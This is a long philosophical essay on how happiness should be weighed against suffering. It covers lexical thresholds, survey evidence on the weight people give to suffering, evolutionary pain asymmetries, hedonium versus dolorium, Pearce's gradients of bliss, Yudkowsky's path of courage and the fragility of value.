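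Anyone who uses *G* − *kB* has to drop Severity. If a tortured life has a value of −1,000 and a slightly bad one has a value of −1, then 1,001 slightly bad lives are worse than the tortured one, whatever *k* is. Many people find this very hard to believe, but Mogensen notes that some specialists in population ethics can't see what is repugnant about it.

A fun theorist might prefer to drop Outweighing. Mogensen describes a theory on which each life gets two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy and meaning, and one for minor pleasures and discomforts. We rank populations by their total deep score and use the total minor score to break ties. Slightly bad lives have a deep score of zero, so no number of them can outweigh a deeply good life. Barely good lives also have a deep score of zero, so they can't make up for torture, and the Very Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow.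 Enough deeply good lives can still make up for torture, however. Nebel develops a more refined theory of this type in *Totalism Without Repugnance*.

This choice matters today as well as in the far future. Mogensen cites estimates that there are 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish. If Outweighing is true and many of these animals have lives slightly worse than nothing, those lives could easily outweigh all human happiness. The best human lives might outweigh all of those animal lives if Outweighing is false.

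Rejecting Transitivity, Separability or Completeness is a less promising way to avoid the conclusion. Mogensen can't take giving up Transitivity seriously. Without Separability, whether we should have children might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which Derek Parfit thought absurd. Giving up Completeness is easier, but the conclusion would still hold for some number of tortured lives rather than one. Even if that number is ten billion, one tortured life in every billion billion would be enough to reach it, on one estimate that puts the expected number of future people at 10^28.

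Some philosophers think most of us already accept a threshold beyond which no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Most citizens learn to live with this, but a few leave and never come back. Readers who sympathise with those who leave may seem to think no amount of joy makes up for the child's suffering.

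Mogensen doubts this, because leaving does nothing for the child. Leaving makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong than as a judgement about which outcome is better. The intuition goes away when Mogensen imagines that the child lives in a far-off country, and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on the suffering but would be destroyed by the effort to relieve it. Jamie Mayerfeld, another philosopher, says his intuition survives this kind of change. Their disagreement makes it harder to rely on Omelas.

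### The trades people make for themselves

Ord argues that people regularly accept suffering for the sake of happiness. They sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time, or stay to the end of a film when they are hungry. Suppose that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by how much they affect that person's own wellbeing. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness (*k* = 3), the trade is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so it makes the world worse even though it is better for everyone in it.

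We could avoid this result by measuring happiness and suffering differently, but Ord thinks the alternatives are worse. Neither happiness nor suffering has a natural unit. If we define the units by moral importance, one unit of each matters equally by definition, so *k* must be 1. Ord concludes that a *k* above 1 either makes no sense or goes against people's interests.

In a short video, Benthamite suggests instead defining one unit of happiness as that of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering in the same way. This makes *k* meaningful, though its value could depend on facts about brains that nobody knows. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that pain is worse *for the person* than equally intense pleasure is good. If this is right, the extra weight is already part of wellbeing. At *k* = 3, a person who accepts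 5 units of pain for 10 of equally intense pleasure is worse off, and Ord's conflict between what is better for everyone and what is better overall disappears. However, this view implies that many people are wrong about their own interests.

Minimalists can say that these trades prevent suffering elsewhere, because exercise wards off illness and leaving the film early would be frustrating. This is plausible for exercise, but less so for someone who puts up with a cold, cramped seat to hear a beautiful piece of music and would not have felt deprived without it.

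None of Ord's everyday examples involves agony, however. Running for a bus doesn't show that someone would accept torture if the reward were large enough, so the examples don't count against the view that happiness can't make up for suffering above some very high threshold. In each example, the same person also gets both the pain and the pleasure. Popper objected especially to offsetting "one man's pain by another man's pleasure", and someone could think that running for a bus is worth the discomfort and still agree with him.

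Ord offers a different explanation of Popper's intuition. When we help a suffering person instead of a happy one, we both relieve suffering and help whoever is worse off. To separate the two, imagine you can either spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If you would choose to give the happiness, at least part of your concern is for the worst off. This is a good test, and many people would probably make that choice. But it involves only minor suffering, so again it doesn't rule out a threshold beyond which happiness can't make up for suffering.

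### A chain of slightly milder pains

Ord's argument against thresholds begins with a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, in which each is barely distinguishable from the next. It seems that no pain in the series could be infinitely worse than its neighbour. If there are a thousand steps, and each pain is at most ten times as bad as the next one down, then agony is at most 10^1000 times as bad as a pinprick, which is enormous but finite. So if a happy year can make up for a pinprick, enough happiness can make up for agony.

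To resist this, a believer in a threshold has to accept that one pain can be infinitely worse than another that feels almost the same, that one more pinprick can make things infinitely worse, or that there is a limit to how much good happiness can do. Ord finds all three very unintuitive, though less so than caring only about suffering.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexicality* defends the idea that one pain can be worse than any number of slightly milder pains. It compares this to the fact that no number of neutral moments is as bad as one slightly bad moment, even though the two feel nearly alike. But neutral moments contain nothing bad to add up, whereas the milder pains are already bad, so the comparison doesn't explain why there should be a dividing line between two similar pains. A more natural place for the line is where suffering becomes unbearable, though that also seems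 to happen by degrees.

According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, lexical views don't need an abrupt break between pains. One alternative is to let extra happiness count for less and less. If the first billion happy lives add 100 units of value, the next billion add 50, the next 25, and so on, the total never reaches 200. If extra suffering doesn't count for less in the same way, no amount of happiness can make up for 200 units of it, even though each pain in Ord's series is only slightly worse than the next.

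Some philosophers have found this pattern attractive. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that Thomas Hurka thought extra happy lives might add less and less value. Parfit considered a similar idea about pleasure, while holding that extra suffering never becomes less bad, but he rejected the idea because of its implications.

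The pattern has two drawbacks for someone who wants a threshold. It violates Separability, because the value of a happy life depends on how many others exist. It also doesn't single out agony, since enough pinpricks would also add up to 200 units, and no amount of happiness could then make up for them. Someone who thinks torture is special still has to explain what separates it from slightly milder pain.

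### When any risk of agony decides the matter

Suppose a million people would love to go to a concert, but holding it adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a fire in which someone suffers beyond the threshold. If no amount of happiness is worth such suffering, it seems that no amount is worth any increase in its probability, so the concert should not go ahead. Nearly everything we do slightly changes the chance that someone will suffer terribly, so happiness would hardly ever affect what we should do. In practice, a threshold would give all suffering beyond it absolute priority. Michael Huemer has argued that lexical theories in general can't deal with risk without such absurdities.

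Small risks add up, which is a problem for the obvious response of ignoring very small probabilities. Someone who takes a million independent one-in-a-million risks of disaster, because each is small enough to ignore, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. If we instead apply the cutoff to all the decisions together, whether a particular concert is acceptable depends on how many others we count with it. Mogensen cites several recent attempts to fit lexical theories to risk, and sets the problem aside because Severity is itself a lexical claim. Nebel's type of theory has the same problem, since it gives deep goods priority.

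The objection has less force when we compare whole futures, because the risk is no longer tiny. A civilisation of 10^28 people would almost certainly include some lives of agony unless it had found a way to prevent them. Someone with a threshold can say that this is the case they were worried about and that what their view implies about concerts doesn't matter much, although they would still need to explain why going to a concert is worth the small risk.

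### What people judge

Researchers have asked people to make these comparisons. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen et al., 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people in all. In one, 474 Americans recruited online imagined a world of a thousand people. Some imagined that each person was either always extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or always extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. They stated what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants stated what percentage of the time in each life would have to be happy, and their average was 75%.

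These answers suggest that most people accept some offsetting, even of suffering like torture. Given the average and spread of the answers about people, at most a third of that group could have answered 100%. The answers about time within a life were similar, which suggests that people don't share Popper's special objection to offsetting one person's pain with another's pleasure.

But participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. So Caviola and colleagues gave another 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. In a further study, they told 278 people that the happiness and unhappiness were both mild and exactly equal in intensity. We can find the *k* implied by each average answer by setting *G* − *kB* to zero.

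| Happy people's level | Unhappy people's level | Happy people required | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% | 0.05 |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% | 160 |
| Mild, stated to be equal | Mild, stated to be equal | 62% | 1.6 |

In the last study, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so a large minority weighed happiness and suffering about equally.

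The two rows that combine mild and extreme feelings are the most revealing. If happy people are at +1 and unhappy people at −100, someone with *k* = 1 should require 99% of people to be happy. If happy people are at +100 and unhappy people at −1, they should require only 1%. Participants' answers moved in the right direction, but far too little for any single *k* to explain them. The studies are therefore decent evidence that people tend to give suffering extra weight, but we can't reliably infer how much from them.

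The wording of the question also strongly affects people's answers. When Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million neutral people, they judged adding an extremely happy person to be about as good as adding an extremely unhappy person was bad. In an evaluation for The Unjournal, Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in that result because he expected people's views to depend on which other populations they could choose.

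People demand far more happiness when they have to cause the suffering themselves. In a pilot study of 172 people, also by Caviola's team, participants needed about a hundred happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. In an earlier pilot by Rozin and Royzman, 14 people considered a button that would put one person through a minute of intense pain and give others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All but one said no number of beneficiaries would be enough. As with Omelas, these answers may reflect a reluctance to do harm more than a view about which outcome is better.

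Brian Tomasik's survey of 99 people comes closer to asking about a threshold. About 45% said they would not accept one minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years of life. Most of them presumably still travel by car, which carries a small risk of such suffering. Either they don't fully believe their answer, or they ignore small probabilities, as defenders of thresholds recommend.

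Participants in another of Caviola's experiments judged happy populations roughly as Hurka's idea would predict. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but on average they preferred one billion to ten billion, and their median ideal size was 1.5 million. With unhappy populations, their preference for the smaller population grew stronger as the numbers rose. The researchers had told them there would be several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation, but some participants may have worried about crowding anyway.

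The largest survey is also the least informative about trade-offs. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, reported on the first 14,866 people to answer a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute put online alongside his book about AI. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, "minimizing suffering" was the most popular answer to a question about what a future civilisation should strive for, with about a third of respondents ranking it highest. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not resemble the general public. Someone with *k* = 1 could also give that answer if they thought suffering was the more urgent problem.

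Even modest differences in *k* can change whether a population's happiness outweighs its suffering. *An Empirical Study on the Human Condition* (Contestabile, 2022) applies the ratios from Caviola's studies to surveys of how people around the world rate their lives, in which happy people outnumber suffering ones. If the two groups feel equally strongly, a bare majority of happy people is enough at *k* = 1, but at *k* = 3 more than three-quarters must be happy.

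Philosophers on both sides appeal to what seems plausible in imagined cases, so it would be odd for them to dismiss what thousands of other people find plausible. The surveys count against the suggestion that only a few theorists give suffering extra weight. They are much weaker evidence about torture and extreme bliss, because few participants can have experienced either, and the rest have to guess how bad or good these would be and may be badly wrong. They are also much weaker evidence about populations too large for anyone to picture.

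## Is pain stronger than pleasure, and does a rich life need it?

People may give suffering extra weight partly because human bodies feel agony more readily than bliss. In *Serious Stories*, part of the fun theory series, Yudkowsky guesses that a highly skilled lover would need hours to produce pleasure as intense as the pain a novice can cause in seconds with a hard kick in the testicles. He had looked up the instruments that interrogators used on people accused of witchcraft, and he knows of no ordinary way to make a person feel as good as those instruments made their victims feel bad.

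In experiments, losing something such as a coffee mug hurts people 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equivalent gain pleases them. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between the pain of torture and the pleasure of sex is much larger. The opposite of torture is hard even to describe. Torture victims will do anything to stop the pain, so an equally strong pleasure might make people do anything to keep it going, which sounds more like addiction than happiness. Yudkowsky wonders whether a pleasure people could resist would really be as strong.

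Severe pain might be easier to cause than great pleasure even if the worst pain is no more intense than the greatest pleasure. The example of the kick shows only that pain is easy to cause. The comparison with torture suggests that the worst human pain is also more intense than the greatest human pleasure, but a different kind of mind might have a different range.

### The strongest joys and pains people remember

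Some people report pleasures that come close to what Yudkowsky was looking for. *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) quotes Dostoevsky, who seems to have had ecstatic epileptic seizures, describing a happiness so great that a person would gladly give up ten years of life for a few seconds of it.

Gómez-Emilsson also surveyed people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, rated each out of ten, and said how many times more intense the top one was than the next. He discarded responses that looked like they came from bots, which left 97. The most common pleasures were falling in love (42 mentions) and the birth of children (41). The most common pains were a father's death (19) and childbirth (16).

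Over half the participants rated their most intense pleasure at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and the same was true of pain. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy take this as tentative evidence that our strongest experiences are at least a hundred times as intense as our mildest. If each step up doubles the intensity, seven steps produce a 128-fold difference. Some people who study pain describe a similar range. Justin Schmidt, who let over 80 species of insect sting him, said that a sting at each level of his four-point scale was as bad as about ten stings at the level below. By that measure, one bullet ant sting is as bad as about a hundred honey bee stings.

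The survey doesn't show whether pain is stronger than pleasure. Someone whose two worst pains had intensities of 100 and 50, and whose two greatest pleasures had intensities of 10 and 5, would rate the top experience as twice as intense as the second in both cases. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy leave the comparison between pain and pleasure to a larger study. The hundredfold range is also an extrapolation, because it assumes that the ratio between a person's top two experiences repeats further down their ranking.

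Even the reported ratios are rough, since participants relied on memory and some may have exaggerated. The questions also did not specify whether an "experience" meant a minute or a month, or whether the pain should be physical or emotional. Presumably nobody in the sample had suffered the kind of torture that Yudkowsky read about, so the survey probably missed the worst human experiences.

### Why evolution made pleasure hard to get

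The usual explanation for the imbalance is that animals have more to lose than to gain at any moment. As *Why would evolution favor more bad* puts it, one good meal helps an animal only a little, but being eaten ends its chances of having more offspring. An animal that fears death much more than it enjoys food should therefore leave more descendants than one that feels both equally.

Christiano (2020), in *Hedonic asymmetries*, offers a further explanation, based on what happens when an animal's feelings are mistaken. Suppose an animal can choose among a thousand activities. The best is worth 10 units to its chances of having descendants, and the next best is worth 9.9. If the best activity feels terrible by mistake, the animal does the next best one instead and loses only 0.1. But if a useless activity feels better than everything else, the animal will do it all day and lose all 10.

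Animals seek out whatever feels best, so even a very rare mistake of this second kind can ruin them. This has put strong evolutionary pressure on animals to close off easy sources of great pleasure. Boredom stops us from repeating one pleasant thing forever, and an aversion to meaningless pleasures keeps us from settling for imitations. Animals needed no such protection from easy sources of great pain, because they avoid them anyway.

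There was also little evolutionary pressure to make pain no stronger than necessary. In *Pain and Unintelligent Design*, Colin McGinn imagines aliens who are in agony whenever they stub a toe. The agony makes them careful, but it also puts them in bed for a week, and a milder pain would presumably have worked just as well. Our own worst pains may be excessive in the same way, since someone who is already doing everything possible to escape a fire gains nothing from hurting twice as much.

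If Christiano is right, creating a very good future is difficult because we are working against defences that evolution built over hundreds of millions of years. He expects that people will become wise enough to get past them. He thinks it unlikely, though possible, that evolution's solution was so general that no mind could ever feel as good as the worst suffering feels bad.

The explanation is more of a problem for fun theorists, because boredom and the dislike of unreal joys are two of their main reasons for rejecting repeated bliss. Christiano treats both as tricks that kept our ancestors from wasting time. A hedonist could conclude that we should get rid of them along with excessive pain. But evolution also gave us pleasure, which isn't worthless just because it evolved, and parents' love for their children, which few people value less once they know where it came from. So an evolutionary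 explanation of boredom doesn't show whether a world without it would be better.

Designers might also have reasons to repeat what evolution did. Christiano's argument applies to any agent that learns from rewards, including an artificial one. An engineer who wants a robot to do useful work must prevent it from finding a way to feel wonderful while doing nothing. Hedonium has no work to do, so nobody would need to make its pleasure hard to get. So the asymmetry might disappear in minds built only to be happy but persist in minds built to be useful.

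### Equal cost in designed minds

In a 2012 essay on hedonium, Carl Shulman argued that pleasure and pain should take the same resources to produce once engineers can design minds freely. By default he expects, "by symmetry", that the greatest amount of pleasure any arrangement of matter can produce per unit of energy equals the greatest amount of pain. An orgasm may be weaker than the pain of a deadly injury, but that is because an animal loses far more descendants by dying than it gains from one sexual act. Shulman sees no problem with the idea of much more intense pleasures.

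A great deal depends on whether this is right. Suppose a civilisation devotes 95 units of energy to hedonium, and 5 units go to dolorium, its equivalent in pain, through accident or malice. With *k* again the weight given to suffering, the result is

*V* = 95*H* − 5*kD*

The future is worth +90 if *H*, *D* and *k* all equal 1. If the same resources produce twenty times as much pain as pleasure, *D* is 20 and the future is worth −5. Someone who thinks the same resources produce equal amounts of each, but gives pain twenty times the weight, also gets −5.

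Shulman suggested distinguishing ordinary hedonists from those who give extra weight to pain by asking how much dolorium they would accept in exchange for a given amount of hedonium. One objection in Knutsson (2017) is that two people who refuse the same trade may disagree about engineering, ethics, or both, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone.

Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We can't say which takes more energy until someone defines a unit of each. One common proposal is to define a unit as the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that a mind can notice. But someone could build a machine that registers an enormous number of tiny differences without suffering especially badly, and this definition would seem to overstate how much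 it suffers.

Shulman thought pleasure and pain were symmetric if measured by such things as agents' choices and the number of neurons involved. Knutsson replied that this needs more explanation. We have to decide what makes a pleasure and a pain equal before we can count the neurons behind each.

Knutsson also points out that *H* and *D* measure efficiency, not intensity. The most efficient hardware might produce a vast number of mild pleasures instead of a few overwhelming ones. The same resources could therefore produce as much total pleasure as total pain even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure. Someone who believes in a lexical threshold cares about how bad the worst experiences get, so the argument from equal efficiency would not reassure them.

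In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding agrees that avoiding the worst outcomes probably mattered more to our ancestors, moment to moment, than achieving the best ones. But he doesn't see why that should make us expect pleasure and suffering to be symmetrical in designed minds. If a completely untroubled state is as good as experience can get, as tranquilists believe, there is no extreme pleasure to match extreme suffering. And even if the two were equally intense, it would not follow that pleasure could make up for suffering.

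Shulman's supporters can reply that people who have never felt extreme bliss should not be confident about its value. Vinding answers that most people have never felt the worst suffering either, so they could be misjudging both. He also cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has often experienced unusual bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive good. Thisdell's testimony is some evidence for that view, but Dostoevsky's is evidence against it, so experiencing extreme bliss doesn't seem to make people agree about its value.

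The intensity of human pain probably explains some, but not all, of the extra weight people give to suffering. Participants in Caviola's studies still gave suffering some extra weight when it was as intense as the happiness. Shulman's argument is strongest against someone who gives suffering extra weight only because human agony is so much more intense than human joy, because that person should expect a better balance in a future of designed minds. Someone who thinks suffering matters more even at equal intensity has no such reason to change their mind.

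Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue more generally that biological minds are a small part of the space of possible minds. Many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that digital minds need not share. This is a good reason not to treat the human range of pleasure and pain as fixed for all minds, but it doesn't assure us that anyone will choose a less painful range. The Center for Reducing Suffering warns that if overwhelming pain motivated animals well in the past, it might motivate designed minds well in a competitive future.

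### Does happiness need contrast?

Even if designers could remove suffering, people might need some of it to enjoy anything. Orwell suspected that we can imagine happiness only as relief. Someone who remembers starving appreciates a loaf of bread more than someone who has only ever eaten cake. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky asks whether removing the worst experiences would make the next worst unbearable, so that a speck of dust in the eye would feel like torture if nothing ever hurt more.

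David Pearce, a British philosopher who has campaigned since 1995 for the abolition of all suffering, disputes the first worry, that happiness needs misery as a contrast. As *Happiness Becomes You* reports, he points out that some people are depressed or in pain their whole lives, and that it would be cruel to tell them they aren't really suffering because they have never been happy. If people can suffer without ever having been happy, it is hard to see why they would need to have suffered in order to be happy.

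Pearce also cites experiments in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. The rats preferred this to food, sleep and sex, and they never developed a tolerance. He considers this kind of life a dead end, but takes it as evidence that pleasure doesn't require relief from anything. An animal can want to repeat something without enjoying it much, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lifelong depression is a more convincing example, but it shows only that people can feel pain without pleasure to contrast it with, and pleasure might work differently.

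People born unable to feel pain provide a more direct test of what happens when the worst physical sensations disappear. Yudkowsky had never heard of such a person finding a shortage of pleasure unbearable, as they might if the mind treated the worst remaining sensation as the new pain. But they have to check themselves for cuts and burns, and according to *When Pain Isn't Painful*, they tend to die young because they lack the motivation to avoid injury that pain gives other people. They seem to feel no pain at all, unlike people with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but don't mind it.

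These cases suggest that people can enjoy life without physical pain, but not that they can enjoy it without any unpleasant feelings. Someone who never feels a burn may still know hunger, fear and grief, and any of these could supply the contrast. The early deaths also show that people who don't feel pain need something else to protect them from injury.

A milder condition may be a better model. Gómez-Emilsson mentions Jo Cameron, a 70-year-old Scottish schoolteacher with a genetic mutation affecting pain, who said giving birth felt like a tickle. According to *Wireheading Done Right*, some lucky people are born with a temperament that lets them enjoy life most of the time. These examples show that people can live without the usual amount of suffering, though not that they can live without any.

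### Gradients of bliss

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life, and that the world's last unpleasant experience will be a precisely datable event. He proposes replacing suffering rather than just removing it. Creatures would respond to differences between degrees of wellbeing, which he calls "gradients of bliss", instead of to a mixture of pleasure and pain.

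Suppose burning a hand feels like −50 to someone and meeting an old friend feels like +50. Adding 60 to every feeling would make the burn +10 and the meeting +110. The burn would still be 100 points worse than the meeting, so the person would have just as much reason to keep away from the fire. They would respond to danger because it made them feel less good, even though it no longer hurt.

Yudkowsky notes that adding the same amount to the value of every outcome wouldn't change an ideal decision-maker's choices, which depend only on the differences in value between outcomes. But if we tried to end a mind's suffering this way, we couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it was now in bliss or still suffering. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, a dialogue by Brian Tomasik, considers a simple learning program whose rewards run from 0 to 1. We could call 0.5 neutral, so that a reward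 of 0.7 is a pleasure and one of 0.3 an equal pain, but the program wouldn't need a neutral point to choose the higher reward.

Human brains have separate circuits for positive and negative feedback, which makes it more plausible that engineers could weaken one without weakening the other. But a replacement for pain might not protect people as well. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* discusses pain as an example of a crude check on a faster learning process that can go badly wrong. Pain is useful partly because it is so hard to ignore. If a burn only slightly reduced someone's pleasure, they might finish a conversation before moving their hand.

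Yudkowsky guesses that a sufficiently skilled designer could replace pain with a strong urge not to do certain things, without the intolerable feeling. Tranquilists would count that urge as suffering if it is a craving for the present experience to be different, however high the person's mood. On their view, gradients of bliss would abolish suffering only if people could move towards something better without being troubled by what they had now.

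In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik writes that he remains very confused about whether artificial minds could run on gradients of bliss. He also doubts that our robot descendants would be altruistic enough to build themselves that way even if they could. Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is very probably right that abolishing suffering is feasible, but he is much less sure that we should want to do it.

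### The path of courage

*Serious Stories* proposes an alternative that Yudkowsky calls the path of courage. It would remove only pain that grinds people down and destroys their minds. Fire and broken legs would still hurt, and so would losing a lover or realising that you had injured a friend. But there would be no starvation, no torture, and no child so damaged by abuse that they grew up to abuse others. People would also be stronger, so the remaining pains would be less frightening.

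He came to this idea through fiction. Writing manuals tell authors that stories are about pain and that every scene should end in disaster, and nearly all the stories he considers great are tragedies. When a successful older author starts letting everything go right for the characters, the books become excruciating to read, and perhaps a life in which everything went right would be excruciating too.

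Yudkowsky sees several problems with this argument. People can go for years without a major disaster and not feel that their lives are empty. Stories may need only striving, which doesn't have to involve pain. Tragedies may seem greater only because human happiness isn't intense enough to make the same impression on a reader. If so, we should improve happiness instead of preserving tragedy. If people disliked a perfectly fortunate life for no good reason, they could change their brains to remove the dislike.

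His better argument is for caution about changing human nature. Human motives conflict and balance each other, and he doesn't know how many large parts we could remove before only a simple pleasure-maximiser remained. Pearce's critics sometimes raise a related worry about the aim itself. In *The Other Side of Happiness*, Bastian (2018) complains that people pursue pleasure and avoid pain in everything from shopping to medicine, but rarely ask what complete success would mean.

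Grief is probably the hardest case for Pearce. Someone who felt only slightly less bliss when a friend they loved died may seem not to have understood what they lost. Pearce could reply that the loss would still matter to them, since it could be the largest drop in wellbeing they ever experienced. But fun theorists think that feelings should fit what has happened, and a pleasant feeling may not fit a friend's death, even if it is much less pleasant than usual. This is a reason to keep some sorrow in a world where people die, but not to keep torture, depression or chronic pain, which don't help anyone appreciate anything.

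If Gómez-Emilsson is right that the worst pains are many times worse than ordinary ones, the path of courage would also remove most of the suffering in the world. Suppose that 1% of painful moments have an intensity of 1,000 and the other 99% have an intensity of 1. The most intense 1% would then account for about 91% of the total pain. The pain Yudkowsky wants to keep might therefore be a small share of the suffering Pearce wants to abolish.

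Yudkowsky prefers the path of courage but doesn't trust his preference. He has not lived both ways, and he may only be afraid of a world so different from his own. He may also prefer it because it seems like the smaller change, but what counts as a small change depends on where people start. Children who grew up without cancer or slavery would not see their world as much improved. They might ask why anyone should still have to suffer a broken heart, and *Romeo and Juliet* might mean less to each generation. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether there would then be any point in waiting to remove the pain that remained.

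### If a rich life can do without suffering

If Pearce is right about what is possible, the fifth imagined future, rich without suffering, is achievable. People could have science, love and difficult projects without anyone being in pain. A path-of-courage world would fall between the fourth and fifth futures. It would contain suffering, but nobody's life would be worse than no life at all.

Either world is acceptable on most of the competing views about happiness and suffering. Someone who believes in a lexical threshold can welcome the path of courage as long as it keeps all suffering below that threshold, and someone who gives suffering extra weight can welcome it if the happiness is large enough. Minimalists and those who give suffering lexical priority would rank the path of courage below an empty universe because of the broken hearts, but would have no such objection to Pearce's world.

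Hedonists would still ask whether the same resources could produce more pleasure as hedonium, and fun theorists would still object to a world of blissful people who never did anything. But hardly anyone would have to defend terrible suffering as necessary for a rich life. Much of the argument would then be about how to get from our world to the better one, and what might go wrong on the way.

The order of the changes would matter. People who lost their pain before they had a replacement would be in the same danger as people born without it. A civilisation that removed sorrow too early might also stop noticing problems it still had to solve. Engineers who knew how to build minds for bliss would probably also know how to build minds for agony. Knutsson notes that even if hardware for pleasure and pain were equally efficient to run, the hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to make.

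## Would a future worth having arise without being aimed at?

Pearce's world and the path of courage would each have to be built on purpose. But a good future might also arise without anyone intending it. Perhaps any civilisation that learns to travel between the stars ends up full of interesting lives, even if it has inherited nothing from us. Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that this is very unlikely. He thinks the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it come reliably and in detail from human morality, including the standards people use to revise it.

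Yudkowsky doesn't give his whole case in this post, which he says depends on about three-quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. But the argument seems to have four premises:

1. Valuable things come about because someone who values them works to produce them.
2. A worthwhile future needs several things at once, and some of these matter so much that losing just one would leave almost nothing of value.
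3. Most possible minds don't care about all of these things, and becoming more intelligent wouldn't make them care.
4. Whoever controls the future will pursue their own goals thoroughly and leave little room for anything else.

Yudkowsky's claim about what a worthwhile future needs is the only one about value. The others are about how minds work and who ends up in charge, so people can agree with him about what will happen and still disagree about how bad it would be.

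Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings who look nothing like us, enjoy things he can't imagine and live lives he could never understand. He thinks the future will look like that if things go right. If they go wrong, he expects something dull, such as an AI that turns every galaxy it can reach into paperclips. People who say they would be happy to let the future go its own way tend to picture exotic alien societies, but he points out that a taste for such societies is itself a human value, which the paperclip-making AI would not share.

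### Three minds with one thing missing

Yudkowsky illustrates his claim about value with three minds, each of which has nearly all human values but lacks one. The first has no sense of boredom and replays its best experience forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, and has done none of these things. The last mind doesn't value experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible, because he is still somewhat confused about consciousness.)

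He considers all three futures close to worthless. He thinks there is more than one value whose absence would be this damaging, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

How much is lost in each case depends on one's axiology:

| View | Replays one experience | Feels discoveries it never makes | Makes discoveries it never feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun theory | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | Nearly everything |
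| Hedonism | Nothing, if no other experience is more pleasant | Nothing, if the feelings are as pleasant | Everything |
| Desire theory | Nothing, if the mind wants only this | Nothing, if the mind wants only the feeling | Depends on whether a mind without feelings has desires that count |
| Minimalism | Nothing, unless something suffers | Nothing, unless something suffers | Nothing, unless something suffers |

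The mind without boredom might even be a hedonist's ideal, since the future it creates could be hedonium. So the three cases can't persuade anyone to accept fun theory, because they give no new reason to believe that variety and reality matter. Anyone who finds the first two futures worthless already believes this.

Hedonists can still accept most of Yudkowsky's conclusion. Paperclips feel nothing, and a mind that didn't care about pleasure probably wouldn't fill the universe with it. On the hedonist view, fewer things have to go right for a future to be good, but someone still has to aim for pleasure.

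Minimalists have much less reason to agree. A universe turned entirely into paperclips contains no suffering, and on their view no future is better than that. They would worry about any suffering along the way, and about a mind with almost human values. Such a mind might create vast numbers of conscious beings, and a small mistake about what hurts them could be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks a future shaped by almost human values could be as worthless as one shaped by entirely different values, but a minimalist could reasonably think it much worse.

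### Why a mind might never get bored

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would be worst. Boredom seems out of place on this list, because we usually think of it as a nuisance. It also seems the most likely of the three to appear in any intelligent mind, since a mind that never tried anything new would miss better ways of getting what it wanted.

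Human boredom is selective. We don't want to get bored with breathing, which we have to keep doing to do anything else, or with very general activities, such as changing our beliefs in response to evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because each one is different, until it can watch its own code running and sees the same few routines repeating forever. He thinks we should look for novelty between the very basic and the very general, in what we learn and do.

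A mind can explore without wanting novelty at all. Suppose a machine has a great many levers. Each lever always pays the same amount, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, and the best one you have found so far pays 9. A new lever pays 5 on average, so trying one costs you 4 on that pull. But there is a 1 in 11 chance that it pays 10, in which case you gain 1 on every later pull. If you have *n* pulls left afterwards, trying it is worthwhile only when

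*n* / 11 > 4

With 44 pulls or fewer left, you should stick with the lever you have. Once you find a lever that pays 10, you should never try another, even with a million pulls to go.

This is a simple case of the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, which a paperclip maker would also face. Early on, it would put a lot of effort into finding better ways to mine stars and bend wire. As the improvements got smaller, it would do less research and eventually use the best known method over and over. This wouldn't be foolish, because it explored only to make more paperclips.

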